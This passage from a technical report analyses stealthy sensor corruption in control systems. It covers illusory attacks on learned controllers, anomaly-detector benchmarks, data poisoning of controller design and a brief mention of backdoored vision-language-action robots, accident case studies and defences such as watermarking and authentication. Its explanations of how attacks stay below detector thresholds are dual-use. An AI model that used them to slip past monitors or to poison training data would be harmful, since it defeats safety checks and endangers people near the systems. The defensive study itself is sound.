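*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022, later revised) compared the two kinds of corruption on learned controllers. It calls an attack *illusory* if the observations it produces follow nearly the same probability distribution as uncorrupted ones, as measured by the divergence described in the previous section. If the two distributions are identical, the attack is *perfect*.

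A one-step example shows what staying hidden costs the attacker. An episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The controller observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the episode ends. Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong one fit the returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues report. Without interference, the average return is then

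(1/3)(2) + (2/3)(1/2) = 1.

An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0. But the controller then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. Over 30 episodes, that is about 20 times instead of 10, which is nearly four standard deviations above the expected count.

To stay hidden, the attacker must keep showing A in one third of episodes. They can do this by showing B whenever the truth is A, and A in half of the cases where the truth is B. The controller then sees A with probability (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3, as before. It acts correctly only when the truth is B and it sees B, which happens in a third of episodes and earns 1/2 each time, so the average return is 1/6.

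How often an attacker can mislead the controller while staying hidden depends on how likely A and B are. If they were equally likely, the attacker could swap them undetectably in every episode, as with the mirror-image robot's reports. If A occurred in only 1% of episodes, a hidden attacker could mislead the controller in at most 2% of them. The example also assumes that the controller never learns its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify this for real systems by noting that a deployed controller generally has to infer its reward from the observations the attacker controls.

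The main experiments used four standard simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a hopping robot (Hopper). The detector was an ensemble of learned dynamics models known as PEDM. A CUSUM rule added up its anomaly scores and was tuned to flag about 3% of episodes without an attack. The table gives the results for the larger of two attack budgets, 0.2 on a scale where the largest normal observation is 1. The conventional attack is learned without regard to detectability.

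| Task | Return, no attack | Return, conventional attack | Episodes flagged | Return, illusory attack | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Cart and pole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attacks did less damage in every task, though the difference hardly matters on the cart and pole, where the pole falls almost immediately either way. Perfect attacks, which had a larger budget, triggered the detector in about 3% of episodes, the same rate as uncorrupted data. On Hopper, a perfect attack lowered the return only to 679.

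The zero for HalfCheetah is odd, because even episodes without false observations should trigger some alarms. The false observations probably followed the expected dynamics more closely than real ones do. If so, a detector that also flagged unusually small residuals might have caught them.

Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 34% of the honest videos as different, 32% of the illusory ones, and over 80% of the conventional ones. With so few viewers and so many false alarms, the study could have missed a moderate difference between honest and illusory videos.

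The experiments on defences used conventional attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that smoothing improved performance by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05, but only 15% at 0.2. Adversarial training improved it by 10% and 8%, respectively. The 61% figure seems inconsistent with their table, where smoothing reduced the learned attack's damage from 85% to 50% at the small budget and from 87% to 72% at the large one. Both sets of figures show smoothing helping less at the larger budget, but the decline is smaller in the table.

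All of this took place in simulation, with an attacker who knew the dynamics and could alter every observation.

### Newer detectors

Detectors for learned controllers have improved since then. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the illusory-attacks paper, uses only two statistics, the average of the observations over an episode and their similarity to a summary of the training data. It was about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing detectors and took about a six-hundredth of the computation. Both statistics describe the observations alone, so a perfect illusory attack would leave their distributions unchanged.

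Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight such detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best score was at least 0.998 for noisy readings, for readings that dropped to zero, and for readings scrambled over time. The best score was 0.697 for observations up to ten steps old, which look plausible by themselves because they are genuine.

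Delay is far from harmless. In a pilot for LIBERO-RIG, carrying out commands 0.4 seconds late cut one model's success from 97% to 1%. (Cui and colleagues left this fault out of the benchmark because software that waits for the arm to settle before planning the next move can fix it.)

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. Its new detector compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous state. This detector scored 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM, and was over a hundred times faster. A simpler version with only the forward prediction separated faulty from clean data about equally well and raised alarms sooner, so the paper recommends it.

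The simpler version is close to the chi-squared test. It measures how improbable each new state is under a Gaussian model of the prediction error r, which works out as

−log q = ½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + constant.

The quadratic term is the chi-squared statistic with a neural network supplying the prediction. The detector compares this value with its normal value at that point in an episode and averages the deviation over 20 steps. Like the chi-squared test, it misses false histories that obey the dynamics. But it counts deviations in both directions, so unlike a plain threshold it might react to observations that fit too well.

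Mittag and colleagues did not test the new detector on false histories. Their main comparison covers noise, dropouts, an abrupt shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. Even on these faults, when the detector's threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 13% of the clean ones. Eight of the fifteen detectors also seemed to find faults in entirely clean episodes, because their scores drift as an episode goes on. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the comparison uses clean data from the same point in the episode.

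### Behaviour outside the training data

If a linear controller multiplies the state estimate by a gain K, an estimation error e changes the action by exactly Ke, so an engineer can predict the consequences. No such formula covers a neural network that receives inputs unlike its training data. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) found that common camera faults such as dead pixels, electronic noise and dirt on the lens could cut the success rate from 90% to as little as 2%. In LIBERO-RIG, remounting the main camera at the middle severity level roughly halved the average success rate, to 44.8%.

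Robustness to one fault also does not predict robustness to another. X-VLA succeeded in 97% of episodes when a calibration error rotated all its movements, but in only 30% when the main camera was moved (both averaged over all severity levels). Extra training on altered images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera was moved, but changed it by at most about one percentage point for faults that left the images unchanged.

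Crude corruption is dangerous because nobody knows how the controller will respond, but it is also the easiest kind to detect. In the camera study, using a network to restore damaged images before they reached the model recovered most of the lost performance. A consistent false history has no damage to restore. The controller receives familiar observations and responds as it learned to, but its actions are meant for a state the system is not in.

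### More weight on the safety filter

A hand-written controller can have its own safety margin. Suppose a vehicle's controller always aims to stop 0.5 m before a barrier. If the position estimate is 0.4 m behind the true position, the vehicle still stops 0.1 m short, even if the filter would have allowed it to hit the barrier. A learned controller might keep the same distance, but nobody can tell from the network's weights, and one trained with the filter in place may keep no distance. The safety argument then depends only on the filter, which needs a correct state estimate even when the controller has none.

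End-to-end control may have one advantage. If the controller works from a camera and the filter from other sensors, a single corruption won't necessarily affect both. A controller with uncorrupted images may keep proposing safe actions while a false estimate deactivates the filter. To rely on this, engineers would need evidence that the controller behaves safely with the filter off, and the experiments on training behind a filter showed that controllers often don't.

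### Corrupted design data

Everything above concerns false measurements during operation, but an attacker can also corrupt the data engineers use to design a controller. The finished controller may then be dangerous even if every later state estimate is correct. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, Anand (2025) proved that an attacker without a model of the system can falsify sensor data so that a standard design method may return a controller that makes the real system unstable. The false data do not trigger a detector that limits how large the measurements are relative to the inputs. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) considered a stricter test, which measures how well the data fit any model the designer considers possible. In their example, the anomaly score stayed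 practically at zero, but deviations in the real system could grow about 2.7-fold per cycle under the resulting controller. Their attacker knows the true model and the design method, and stops interfering before the controller goes into service. Vision-language-action models face a related risk. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes poisoned training data that make a robot misbehave only when it starts from particular joint positions. Monitoring the sensors in operation cannot undo any of this, but a safety filter whose model comes from separate, uncorrupted data can still block the unsafe actions.

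## Has this happened in real systems?

This has happened several times. The best-documented cases are accidents in which a sensor froze, reached the end of its range, or gave a correct reading that the software rejected. All the systems described here used conventional, hand-designed controllers, so the cases show how real state estimates and checks fail, but not how a learned controller would respond to a false estimate.

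### A Mars lander with a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli module to Mars to practise landing there. On 19 October 2016 its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The module was supposed to release the parachute at a set altitude and then brake with its thrusters, but it crashed. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the inquiry board's findings on the cause.

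The software needed two instruments to estimate altitude. An inertial measurement unit measured how fast the module was rotating, and the software added up these rates to find out which way it was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the module's own axis. That distance equals the altitude only if the axis is vertical, so the software corrected for the estimated tilt:

altitude = radar range × cos(tilt)

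As the parachute inflated, the module began to swing, and for a moment it rotated faster than the inertial unit could measure. The unit set a flag to show that its reading had reached the maximum. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the module was rotating steadily at that maximum rate. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added only 3 degrees to the estimated tilt even at 200 degrees per second. But the flag lasted much longer, and since the module was actually swinging back and forth, the estimated tilt ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the module were hanging almost upside down.

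The swinging soon died away and the rotation readings became accurate again, but the estimated tilt stayed wrong because it was a running sum of the readings and no other measurement corrected it. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so with that estimated tilt, a correct radar range of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km.

The software had a check for this kind of mismatch. After the radar came on, it compared the changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the inertial unit. The two disagreed for more than five seconds. However, the designers had considered only radar faults as a possible cause, and they knew that the module could not land without the radar. They had therefore programmed the software to start using the radar data after five seconds even if the check failed. The software then combined correct radar ranges with a false tilt, and no limit stopped it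 from accepting the resulting negative altitude.

The estimated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it and started the thrusters. It was programmed to stop them once the module's energy, calculated from altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, an altitude of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram, and even a speed of 150 m/s contributes only about 11,000, so the total was far below the threshold from the start. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The module was actually about 3.7 km above the ground, and it hit the surface 34 seconds later at about 150 m/s.

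ESA's software specialists found that the software had performed as expected, even reproducing a sign error from the specification. The sign error made no difference because a large error in either direction would have had the same effect. The inquiry board listed several simple checks that could have exposed the corrupted estimate. For example, an altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and a module hanging upside down could not have received radar echoes from the ground.

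The team could also have foreseen the inertial unit's saturation. One of their simulations had produced a rotation rate above 150 degrees per second, but their parachute model left out the canopy pulsing that can cause such rates. When NASA engineers simulated the same descent with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the unit's limit. After the unit was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at that limit.

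### A Moon lander that rejected a correct reading

Schiaparelli's software kept using data that had failed a consistency check. The Japanese company ispace's first lunar lander failed in the opposite way in April 2023, when its software stopped using correct data.

On its way to the landing site, the lander flew over a crater's rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in height above the ground. The reading differed from the altitude the software expected by more than its designers had allowed for. According to ispace (2023), the software wrongly classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on.

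Engineers had added this rule to protect the lander from a hardware fault in the sensor, and many observers include a similar one. If the residual r exceeds a limit, the observer treats the reading as an outlier and leaves out the correction L r, so the new estimate is the model's prediction. This works well for a single bad reading, but if the estimate is wrong, leaving out the correction leaves the error in place. An altitude estimate that is 3 km too low will still be about 3 km too low in the next cycle, so the next correct reading fails the test as well. The rule can keep rejecting good data indefinitely, even if nobody programmed it to exclude the sensor permanently.

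Khazraei's proof that discarding outliers can protect a stable plant assumed that the values used for comparison were correct, but on the ispace lander they were wrong. According to Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater*, the landing simulations had left out the terrain along the route.

The lander then completed its planned braking sequence. It was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as it should have been at touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but ispace (2023) found that it was still about 5 km above the surface. The crater rim accounts for about 3 km of that error, and some of the rest may have built up afterwards, when no altitude reading could correct the estimate. MENews247's *Flight data analysis confirms ispace’s Hakuto-R Mission 1* (2025) reports that the lander ran out of fuel and crashed. In lunar gravity, a free fall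 from 5 km ends at more than 120 m/s.

Each lander's rule was reasonable in itself. If Schiaparelli's radar had been faulty, ignoring the disagreement might have been the only chance of landing, and if ispace's rangefinder had failed, rejecting its data would have been right. A large residual does not show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. Both teams had decided in advance to treat the sensor that measured distance to the ground as the faulty one, but on both landers that sensor was working.

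### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

Seven people died on 27 November 2008 when an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and flight 888T was a check flight before the handover. David and Sartorius, investigators at the BEA, the French air accident authority, describe the accident in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

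An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. Above a certain angle the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The A320's flight computers normally prevent this by limiting the angle of attack, whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. These *protections* are in effect a safety filter with a human pilot as the controller, much like Auto GCAS on the F-16.

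The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each with a small vane that turns with the airflow. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze while the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet. The sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the BEA's final report, which Albright (2016) quotes at length. Both values are normal for cruising flight. The monitoring system compared the sensors, but these two had stopped at almost the same time and angle, so it did not warn the crew.

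The crew planned to demonstrate the protections by slowing the aircraft until they activated. Airbus's manual for such checks specifies an altitude of 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet after air traffic control refused some earlier requests. The captain reduced thrust to idle, and the speed fell from 166 knots to 99. The true angle of attack rose, but the protections still received an angle of about 4 degrees and did not activate. Then the stall warning sounded, because the third sensor was still working.

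The speed display was misleading too. It marks the speeds at which the protections should begin to act and at which the aircraft reaches its maximum permitted angle. In steady flight the lift has to equal the weight, and lift is roughly proportional to V²(α − α₀), where V is the speed, α the angle of attack and α₀ the angle at which the wings produce no lift. The speed at which the aircraft would reach a limiting angle α_lim is therefore roughly

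V_lim = V √[ (α − α₀) / (α_lim − α₀) ].

With a correct α, this limit stays constant as the aircraft slows down, because α rises to compensate for the falling V. With α frozen, the square root is constant and the limit falls with the speed. If the root were 0.6, the display would put the limit at 100 knots when the aircraft was flying at 166, and at 59 knots when it had slowed to 99. The limit would always be 60% of the current speed, so the aircraft would never appear to reach it. The BEA found this proportionality in the displayed speeds.

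One comparison did reveal a problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The results differed enough to trigger the message CHECK GW (gross weight) on a cockpit screen. The crew did not notice the message, and even if they had, they would still have had to trace a message about weight to a frozen angle-of-attack sensor.

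The crash could have been avoided despite the false readings. When the stall warning sounded, the captain increased thrust and pushed the nose down, as pilots were trained to do. But during the deceleration the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to its full nose-up position. The flight computers then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody reset the stabiliser by hand. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees above the horizon, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

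The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration, while the blocked sensors prevented the protections from working. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the Airbus manual requires crews to expect that the system they are testing may fail and to decide beforehand how to end the test.

### How a vote can reject the correct sensor

Six years later, the same kind of fault caused a protection to act when it should not have. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board froze as the plane climbed out of Bilbao, Spain. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigation bureau, describes the incident in detail, including the rule for comparing the sensors.

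The flight computers take the average of all three angles. If one sensor's value differs from that average by more than a threshold, they reject the unit that supplies it. Suppose two sensors are frozen at f and the third correctly reads t. The average is (2f + t)/3, so the distances from it are

- |t − f| / 3 for each frozen sensor
- 2|t − f| / 3 for the correct one.

The correct sensor is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so it crosses the threshold first. For example, if f = 4.5 degrees and t = 1.5 degrees, the average is 3.5 degrees. The frozen sensors differ from it by 1 degree and the correct one by 2. The rule works well when a single sensor fails, but when two fail in the same way, it identifies the correct sensor as the faulty one.

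Rejecting the third sensor hardly affected the protection at first, because the computers had been using its value only for the comparison. As long as the units for sensors 1 and 2 are available, all further calculations use only those two.

The sensors had frozen at an angle that was harmless at the time. But the angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. By the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, this limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees. The frozen sensors indicated 4.5 degrees, so the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the protection activated, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct.

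The commander took over, pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet lower than before. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. A maintenance message pointed to sensor 3, the one that was working. The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who had received readings from all three sensors. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit for sensor 3 if necessary, which changed nothing. Later the technicians realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2 almost an hour after the descent began. That left the system without enough accepted units to keep the protection active, and the aircraft flew normally again. Nobody was hurt.

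On flight 888T the frozen angle was lower than the true one, so the protection did not act when the aircraft needed it. On the A321 the frozen angle was above the limit in force, so the protection pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. This can be just as dangerous as the protection failing to act, because a filter strong enough to override a pilot's mistakes can also override correct inputs. Airbus warned operators that in such a case even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. As a temporary measure, it told crews to switch off two of the three units, which removes the protection.

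All three sensors can also fail together. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), an emergency directive from the European aviation regulator, describes an Airbus A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor became blocked during a climb. When this happens, none of the readings being compared is correct.

Sensors on the same aircraft go through the same rinse and the same cold air, so they don't fail independently. This weakens the usual case for redundant sensors, which is that several are unlikely to fail at once. If each sensor froze on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others, a given pair would both freeze on only one flight in 100 million. The angle of attack also hardly changes in steady flight, so two sensors that freeze a minute or two apart will freeze at similar angles and still agree.

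### Deliberate false data

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of someone deliberately falsifying measurements to hide damage. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. Analysts who examined its code found that it recorded readings during normal operation and played them back while it drove the centrifuges outside their operating range, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

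This matches the replay scenario of Teixeira and colleagues but differs from both landing accidents. The landers' software found a large mismatch and responded to it wrongly. A good replay produces no mismatch, so an operator or safety program that sees only the replayed values has nothing to respond to, however well its rules are designed. An independent vibration sensor, or someone standing next to the centrifuges, could still have detected that something was wrong.

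False satellite-navigation signals affect ordinary air traffic. In recent years, airline crews flying near conflict zones have repeatedly reported that their navigation systems showed the wrong position. Most of the signals are probably aimed at drones and missiles, but airliners within range receive them too.

A false position can affect the aircraft's ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's reported position with a stored map of the terrain. The system may warn the crew to pull up when there is no high ground nearby, or fail to warn them when there is. After repeated false warnings, crews may learn to ignore the system or switch it off, as F-16 pilots might have done with Auto GCAS. Even a crew that knows the signals are false may lose a protection they would need near real mountains.

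### Are accidents evidence about attacks?

These cases show that a false estimate can get past the checks in systems that experienced teams designed and reviewed, but not how often attackers could gain the access they would need or how many would try.

The lander accidents provide little evidence about stealthy attacks in the sense used so far, because neither error was hidden. Schiaparelli's consistency check failed for more than five seconds, and ispace's software detected the 3 km discrepancy at the crater rim. The accidents do show that detecting a mismatch is not enough. If the system responds to an alarm by discarding the correct sensor, the alarm contributes to the failure. Analyses that count an attack as defeated once it triggers the detector omit this possibility.

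Flight 888T comes closer to a stealthy attack, since two false readings agreed with each other and the monitoring system gave no warning. Water had frozen in both sensors, but an attacker with access to them could produce the same agreement. Common causes like this make the Airbus cases better evidence about attacks than unrelated sensor faults would be, because one intruder may also reach several sensors at once. However, the third sensor and the weight comparison both contradicted the frozen readings, so a deliberate attacker would have had to know about them and falsify them too.

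Accident records also give a poor idea of how common such weaknesses are, because investigators normally look this closely only after something has gone badly wrong. Schiaparelli's inquiry board wrote that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other root causes would probably have remained unknown. The landing would then have counted as evidence that the design was sound, despite the missing checks. An attacker who studies a design can look for such weaknesses without waiting for an accident.

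Technicians found the fault on the A321 by going back to the individual sensor readings. They had the same three angles as the flight computers, but they could consider that the two that agreed might both be wrong. If a learned controller had been flying the aircraft using only the angle the computers chose, it would not have received the reading that contradicted that angle.

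## What evidence can expose a corrupted estimate?

The technicians who diagnosed the A321 could compare the two frozen sensors with a third that had not frozen. Every check on a state estimate likewise needs information that the corruption does not control. Once false readings have nearly the same distribution as genuine ones, no test on those readings alone can reliably tell them apart. Engineers can get the needed information from a secret signal in the commands, a cryptographic key, another sensor, or a secret change to the system.

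### A secret signal in the commands

Replayed readings look normal because they are genuine readings from an earlier time. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) sets out when this defeats a chi-squared test. If the effect of the starting point fades in the combined observer and controller, as it did in the scalar replay example, the test is useless. If the combination amplifies old differences, the residuals soon grow and reveal the replay. The first case is too common for engineers to count on the second, so the paper's method changes the commands.

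*Watermarking* adds a small random number to every command. The controller keeps a record of these numbers, which an attacker doesn't have. This can expose replayed readings, because they contain the response to old numbers instead of the current ones.

Consider a tank whose level changes in each cycle by the amount the pump adds or removes, plus a random disturbance w with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The controller corrects half of the measured deviation from the target and adds a watermark e with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Sensor noise is small enough to ignore. The residual is the new reading minus the level predicted from the previous reading and the command. With genuine readings,

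r(k+1) = w(k).

If the readings are τ cycles old, the controller's ordinary correction cancels out, because the same reading always produces the same correction. The watermarks do not cancel:

r(k+1) = w(k−τ) + e(k−τ) − e(k).

The test multiplies each residual by the watermark in the command that preceded it, then averages the products. With genuine readings, the average is zero apart from chance variation. Under replay, it is −0.25, the negative of the watermark's variance. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) derives the same result for systems with many state variables.

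Over 100 cycles with genuine readings, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so −0.25 is five standard deviations from zero. An alarm threshold of −0.15 would catch about 93% of 100-cycle windows with replayed readings and raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of those with genuine readings. At ten cycles a second, that is one false alarm every two hours.

The replay also raises the average squared residual from 1 to 1.5, so the watermark makes the replay easier to detect with the chi-squared test too. But when the watermark is weak, the correlation test needs far fewer cycles. With a 0.1 cm watermark, it reaches five standard deviations in 2,500 cycles, while averaging the squared residuals takes about 125,000.

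The watermark worsens control, in this example by increasing the variance of the tank level by 25%. Halving the watermark's amplitude cuts the added variance to a quarter but makes detection take four times as long. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats choosing the strength as an optimisation between control performance and detection. For standard linear controllers, designers can vary the strength without recalculating the controller. Jang proves that this also holds for a class of controllers that give extra weight to rare, severe outcomes, provided the objective being minimised includes the watermark. No such theorem covers a neural network, so engineers would have to measure how much the watermark worsens its control.

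Watermarking can be too slow for an unstable system. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 every cycle, a 1 cm deviation exceeds 10 m in 38 cycles, long before a test that averages over 100 cycles is complete. The test also misses any corruption that leaves the response to the commands intact. A slipping sensor, for example, adds an error to a genuine reading that still contains the watermark's effect. That effect also survives the fake state that hid an attack from every detector. An attacker who can read the commands can also add the expected response to false readings.

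### Authenticated measurements

A *message authentication code* is a short number that a sensor computes from its reading and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation, and rejects the message if the results differ. Someone who alters the reading on the network cannot produce a matching code without the key. The calculation must also include a counter or time stamp, or an old message would still pass.

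Authentication codes take computing time and space in each message. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) gives this overhead as the reason the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units, has no authentication.

Khazraei and Pajic asked whether authenticating messages only occasionally is enough, assuming that the attacker knows which messages carry an authentication code. They show that, with some kinds of detector, one authentication in every interval of limited length keeps the estimation error bounded under any undetected attack.

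The earlier scalar recursion shows why this can work. Suppose the system multiplies the estimation error by 1.2 each cycle, the gain is 0.4, and any residual above 0.1 raises an alarm. In an authenticated cycle the reading is genuine, so the residual equals the estimation error, apart from noise. The attacker must therefore reduce the error to 0.1 or less before that cycle to avoid an alarm. But false readings that avoid the alarm can shift the error by at most 0.04 per cycle, and an error above 0.2 grows by more than that on its own. Once the error passes 0.2, the attacker cannot reduce it before the next authenticated cycle, however long the interval.

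If the factor is 1, the error does not grow by itself, so the attacker can raise it and lower it again between checks. When one reading in 50 is authenticated, the error can peak at about 1 without triggering an alarm.

Both limits assume that the attacker wants to stay hidden. An attacker who accepts an alarm at the next authenticated reading can increase the error throughout the interval before it. With a factor of 1.2, the error can reach nearly 11, as in the earlier table, in 22 cycles. The interval between authenticated readings therefore has to be shorter than the time an error takes to become dangerous. For a fast unstable system, this may mean authenticating almost every message.

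Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sensor was right. The frozen vanes on flight 888T could have sent authenticated readings of about 4 degrees. A satellite-navigation receiver can likewise authenticate a position it computed from counterfeit signals. Malware on the control computer can also change a reading after it has passed the authentication check.

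### A physically separate sensor

A second sensor that measures the same quantity can expose a corrupted estimate. The simplest test subtracts one reading from the other and raises an alarm if the average difference exceeds a tolerance.

The second sensor can be much noisier than the first. In the vehicle example, a position offset of 0.2 m deactivated the safety filter but left no lasting trace in the residual. Suppose a second position sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, five times that of the first. Averaged over ten cycles, or one second, the difference between the two sensors' readings has a standard deviation of about 0.03 m. The offset shifts this average by about six standard deviations, and the shift lasts as long as the offset does.

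Averaging removes noise but not calibration errors. If the two sensors can normally disagree by 5 cm, the tolerance has to be at least that large, so a false offset of 5 cm can pass the check. Near the barrier, an offset of that size made a collision certain after about half a second. The safety margin therefore has to include the tolerance. Designers also have to pay for the second sensor and its wiring, maintenance and calibration.

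Comparing two sensors fails if both go wrong together, as the Airbus vanes did. Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a wheel-rotation counter, are less likely to share a fault. They should also use separate network connections, because one intruder may otherwise reach both. A disagreement between two sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong.

Existing sensors can sometimes help expose a corrupted estimate. For *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. They found 4,310 pairs of signals with highly significant correlations. For one pair with a correlation of 0.9996, they compared a model that predicted a signal from its own past with one that also used the other signal. Using both signals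 left an attacker less room to falsify readings undetected, assuming the attacker altered only one of them. But a correlation can change when the plant's operation changes, so operators should find out why two signals move together before relying on it.

### Changing the system in secret

An attacker must know what a good fit looks like to make false readings fit the model. In the power-grid section, adding 2 to the readings of two meters went unnoticed because both measured the same quantity. Suppose the operator secretly rescales the second meter so that it reports 1.5 times the quantity. Adding 2 to both readings now shifts the estimate by 1.54 and the residuals by 0.46 and −0.31, and a residual test can catch those residual changes. Reconfiguring a grid's lines has a similar effect because it changes the matrix H.

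Engineers call such unpredictable changes a *moving target defence*. In *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019) leave the plant unchanged and attach an extra system with randomly varying parameters. This system responds to the plant's state without affecting the plant's performance. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) suggests using a circuit with variable resistors or capacitors. The defender knows the current parameter values and can predict what the extra sensors should report, but an attacker who doesn't know them has to guess.

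This takes additional hardware and a way to keep both ends supplied with the same secret values. An attacker can also learn those values from the readings. In the two-meter example, anyone who can read both genuine meters will notice at once that one reports 1.5 times the other, and can scale the false data to match. A system with more unknown parameters takes longer to work out, but the 2017 paper warns that identification gets easier the longer a configuration stays in place. Ueda and Kwon recommended new coefficients for every run of their robot for the same reason. Griffioen and colleagues also propose nonlinear sensors, which make it harder to infer the parameters from the readings. None of these measures helps against an intruder on the control computer, where the current values are stored.

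### How to measure a detector

Papers on detectors usually report the share of attacks caught and how often the detector raised false alarms. Urbina and colleagues use a room-sized experimental water-treatment plant to show how misleading these measures can be.

One stage of the plant doses water with acid to keep its pH near 7. Below a pH of 5, the water damages filter membranes and pipes. Urbina and colleagues first tried simple attacks, such as reporting a falsely high pH so that the acid pump kept running. A CUSUM detector caught 100% of them. They then assumed an attacker who knows the detector and always keeps its statistic below the alarm threshold, which makes the detection rate 0% by definition. The detector was the same both times, so the two rates reflect the choice of attacks more than the quality of the detector.

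In one proposed graph for comparing detectors, the horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms, which determines whether operators can tolerate the detector. The vertical axis shows how far an undetected attack can push a chosen variable, such as the pH, per unit of time. Varying a detector's threshold traces a curve. If one detector's curve lies below another's, it allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

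The detector's model of the process made a large difference on this measure. With a linear model of the pH, an undetected attack could push the water below pH 5 in less than three minutes. With a large nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. No model prevented this indefinitely, but the extra minutes could give an operator time to notice.

In another stage, false readings made a water tank overfill. The controller closes the inlet at 0.8 m and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attack succeeds once the reading is 0.3 m too low. A plain threshold on the residual prevented this only at settings that caused very frequent false alarms. CUSUM kept the error below 0.3 m with one false alarm every 170 minutes. An attacker can keep every residual just below a plain threshold forever without raising an alarm. CUSUM instead adds up the residuals across cycles, subtracting a constant b each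 cycle, so once the total is close to its threshold, each further deviation can be no larger than b.

In simulations of a power grid's frequency, a model that took the control commands into account allowed errors about ten times smaller than one that only extrapolated from past readings. The commands give the model information that someone who alters only the sensors does not control. Changing the controller helped less. Adding an integral term, which makes the controller respond to accumulated error, eventually corrected the harm from false actuator commands but did not change the long-term harm from false sensor readings.

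The graph has limits too. Its vertical axis is only as reliable as the search for the worst attack, and a better attack would raise the curve. The detector places no limit on the error caused by corruption that leaves no trace in the residual. In an unstable system the error accelerates, so its average growth rate over ten minutes is a poor guide to its growth in the next minute. Even so, designers must estimate damage to draw the graph, and a detection rate does not include that information.

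### Finding a constant bias sooner

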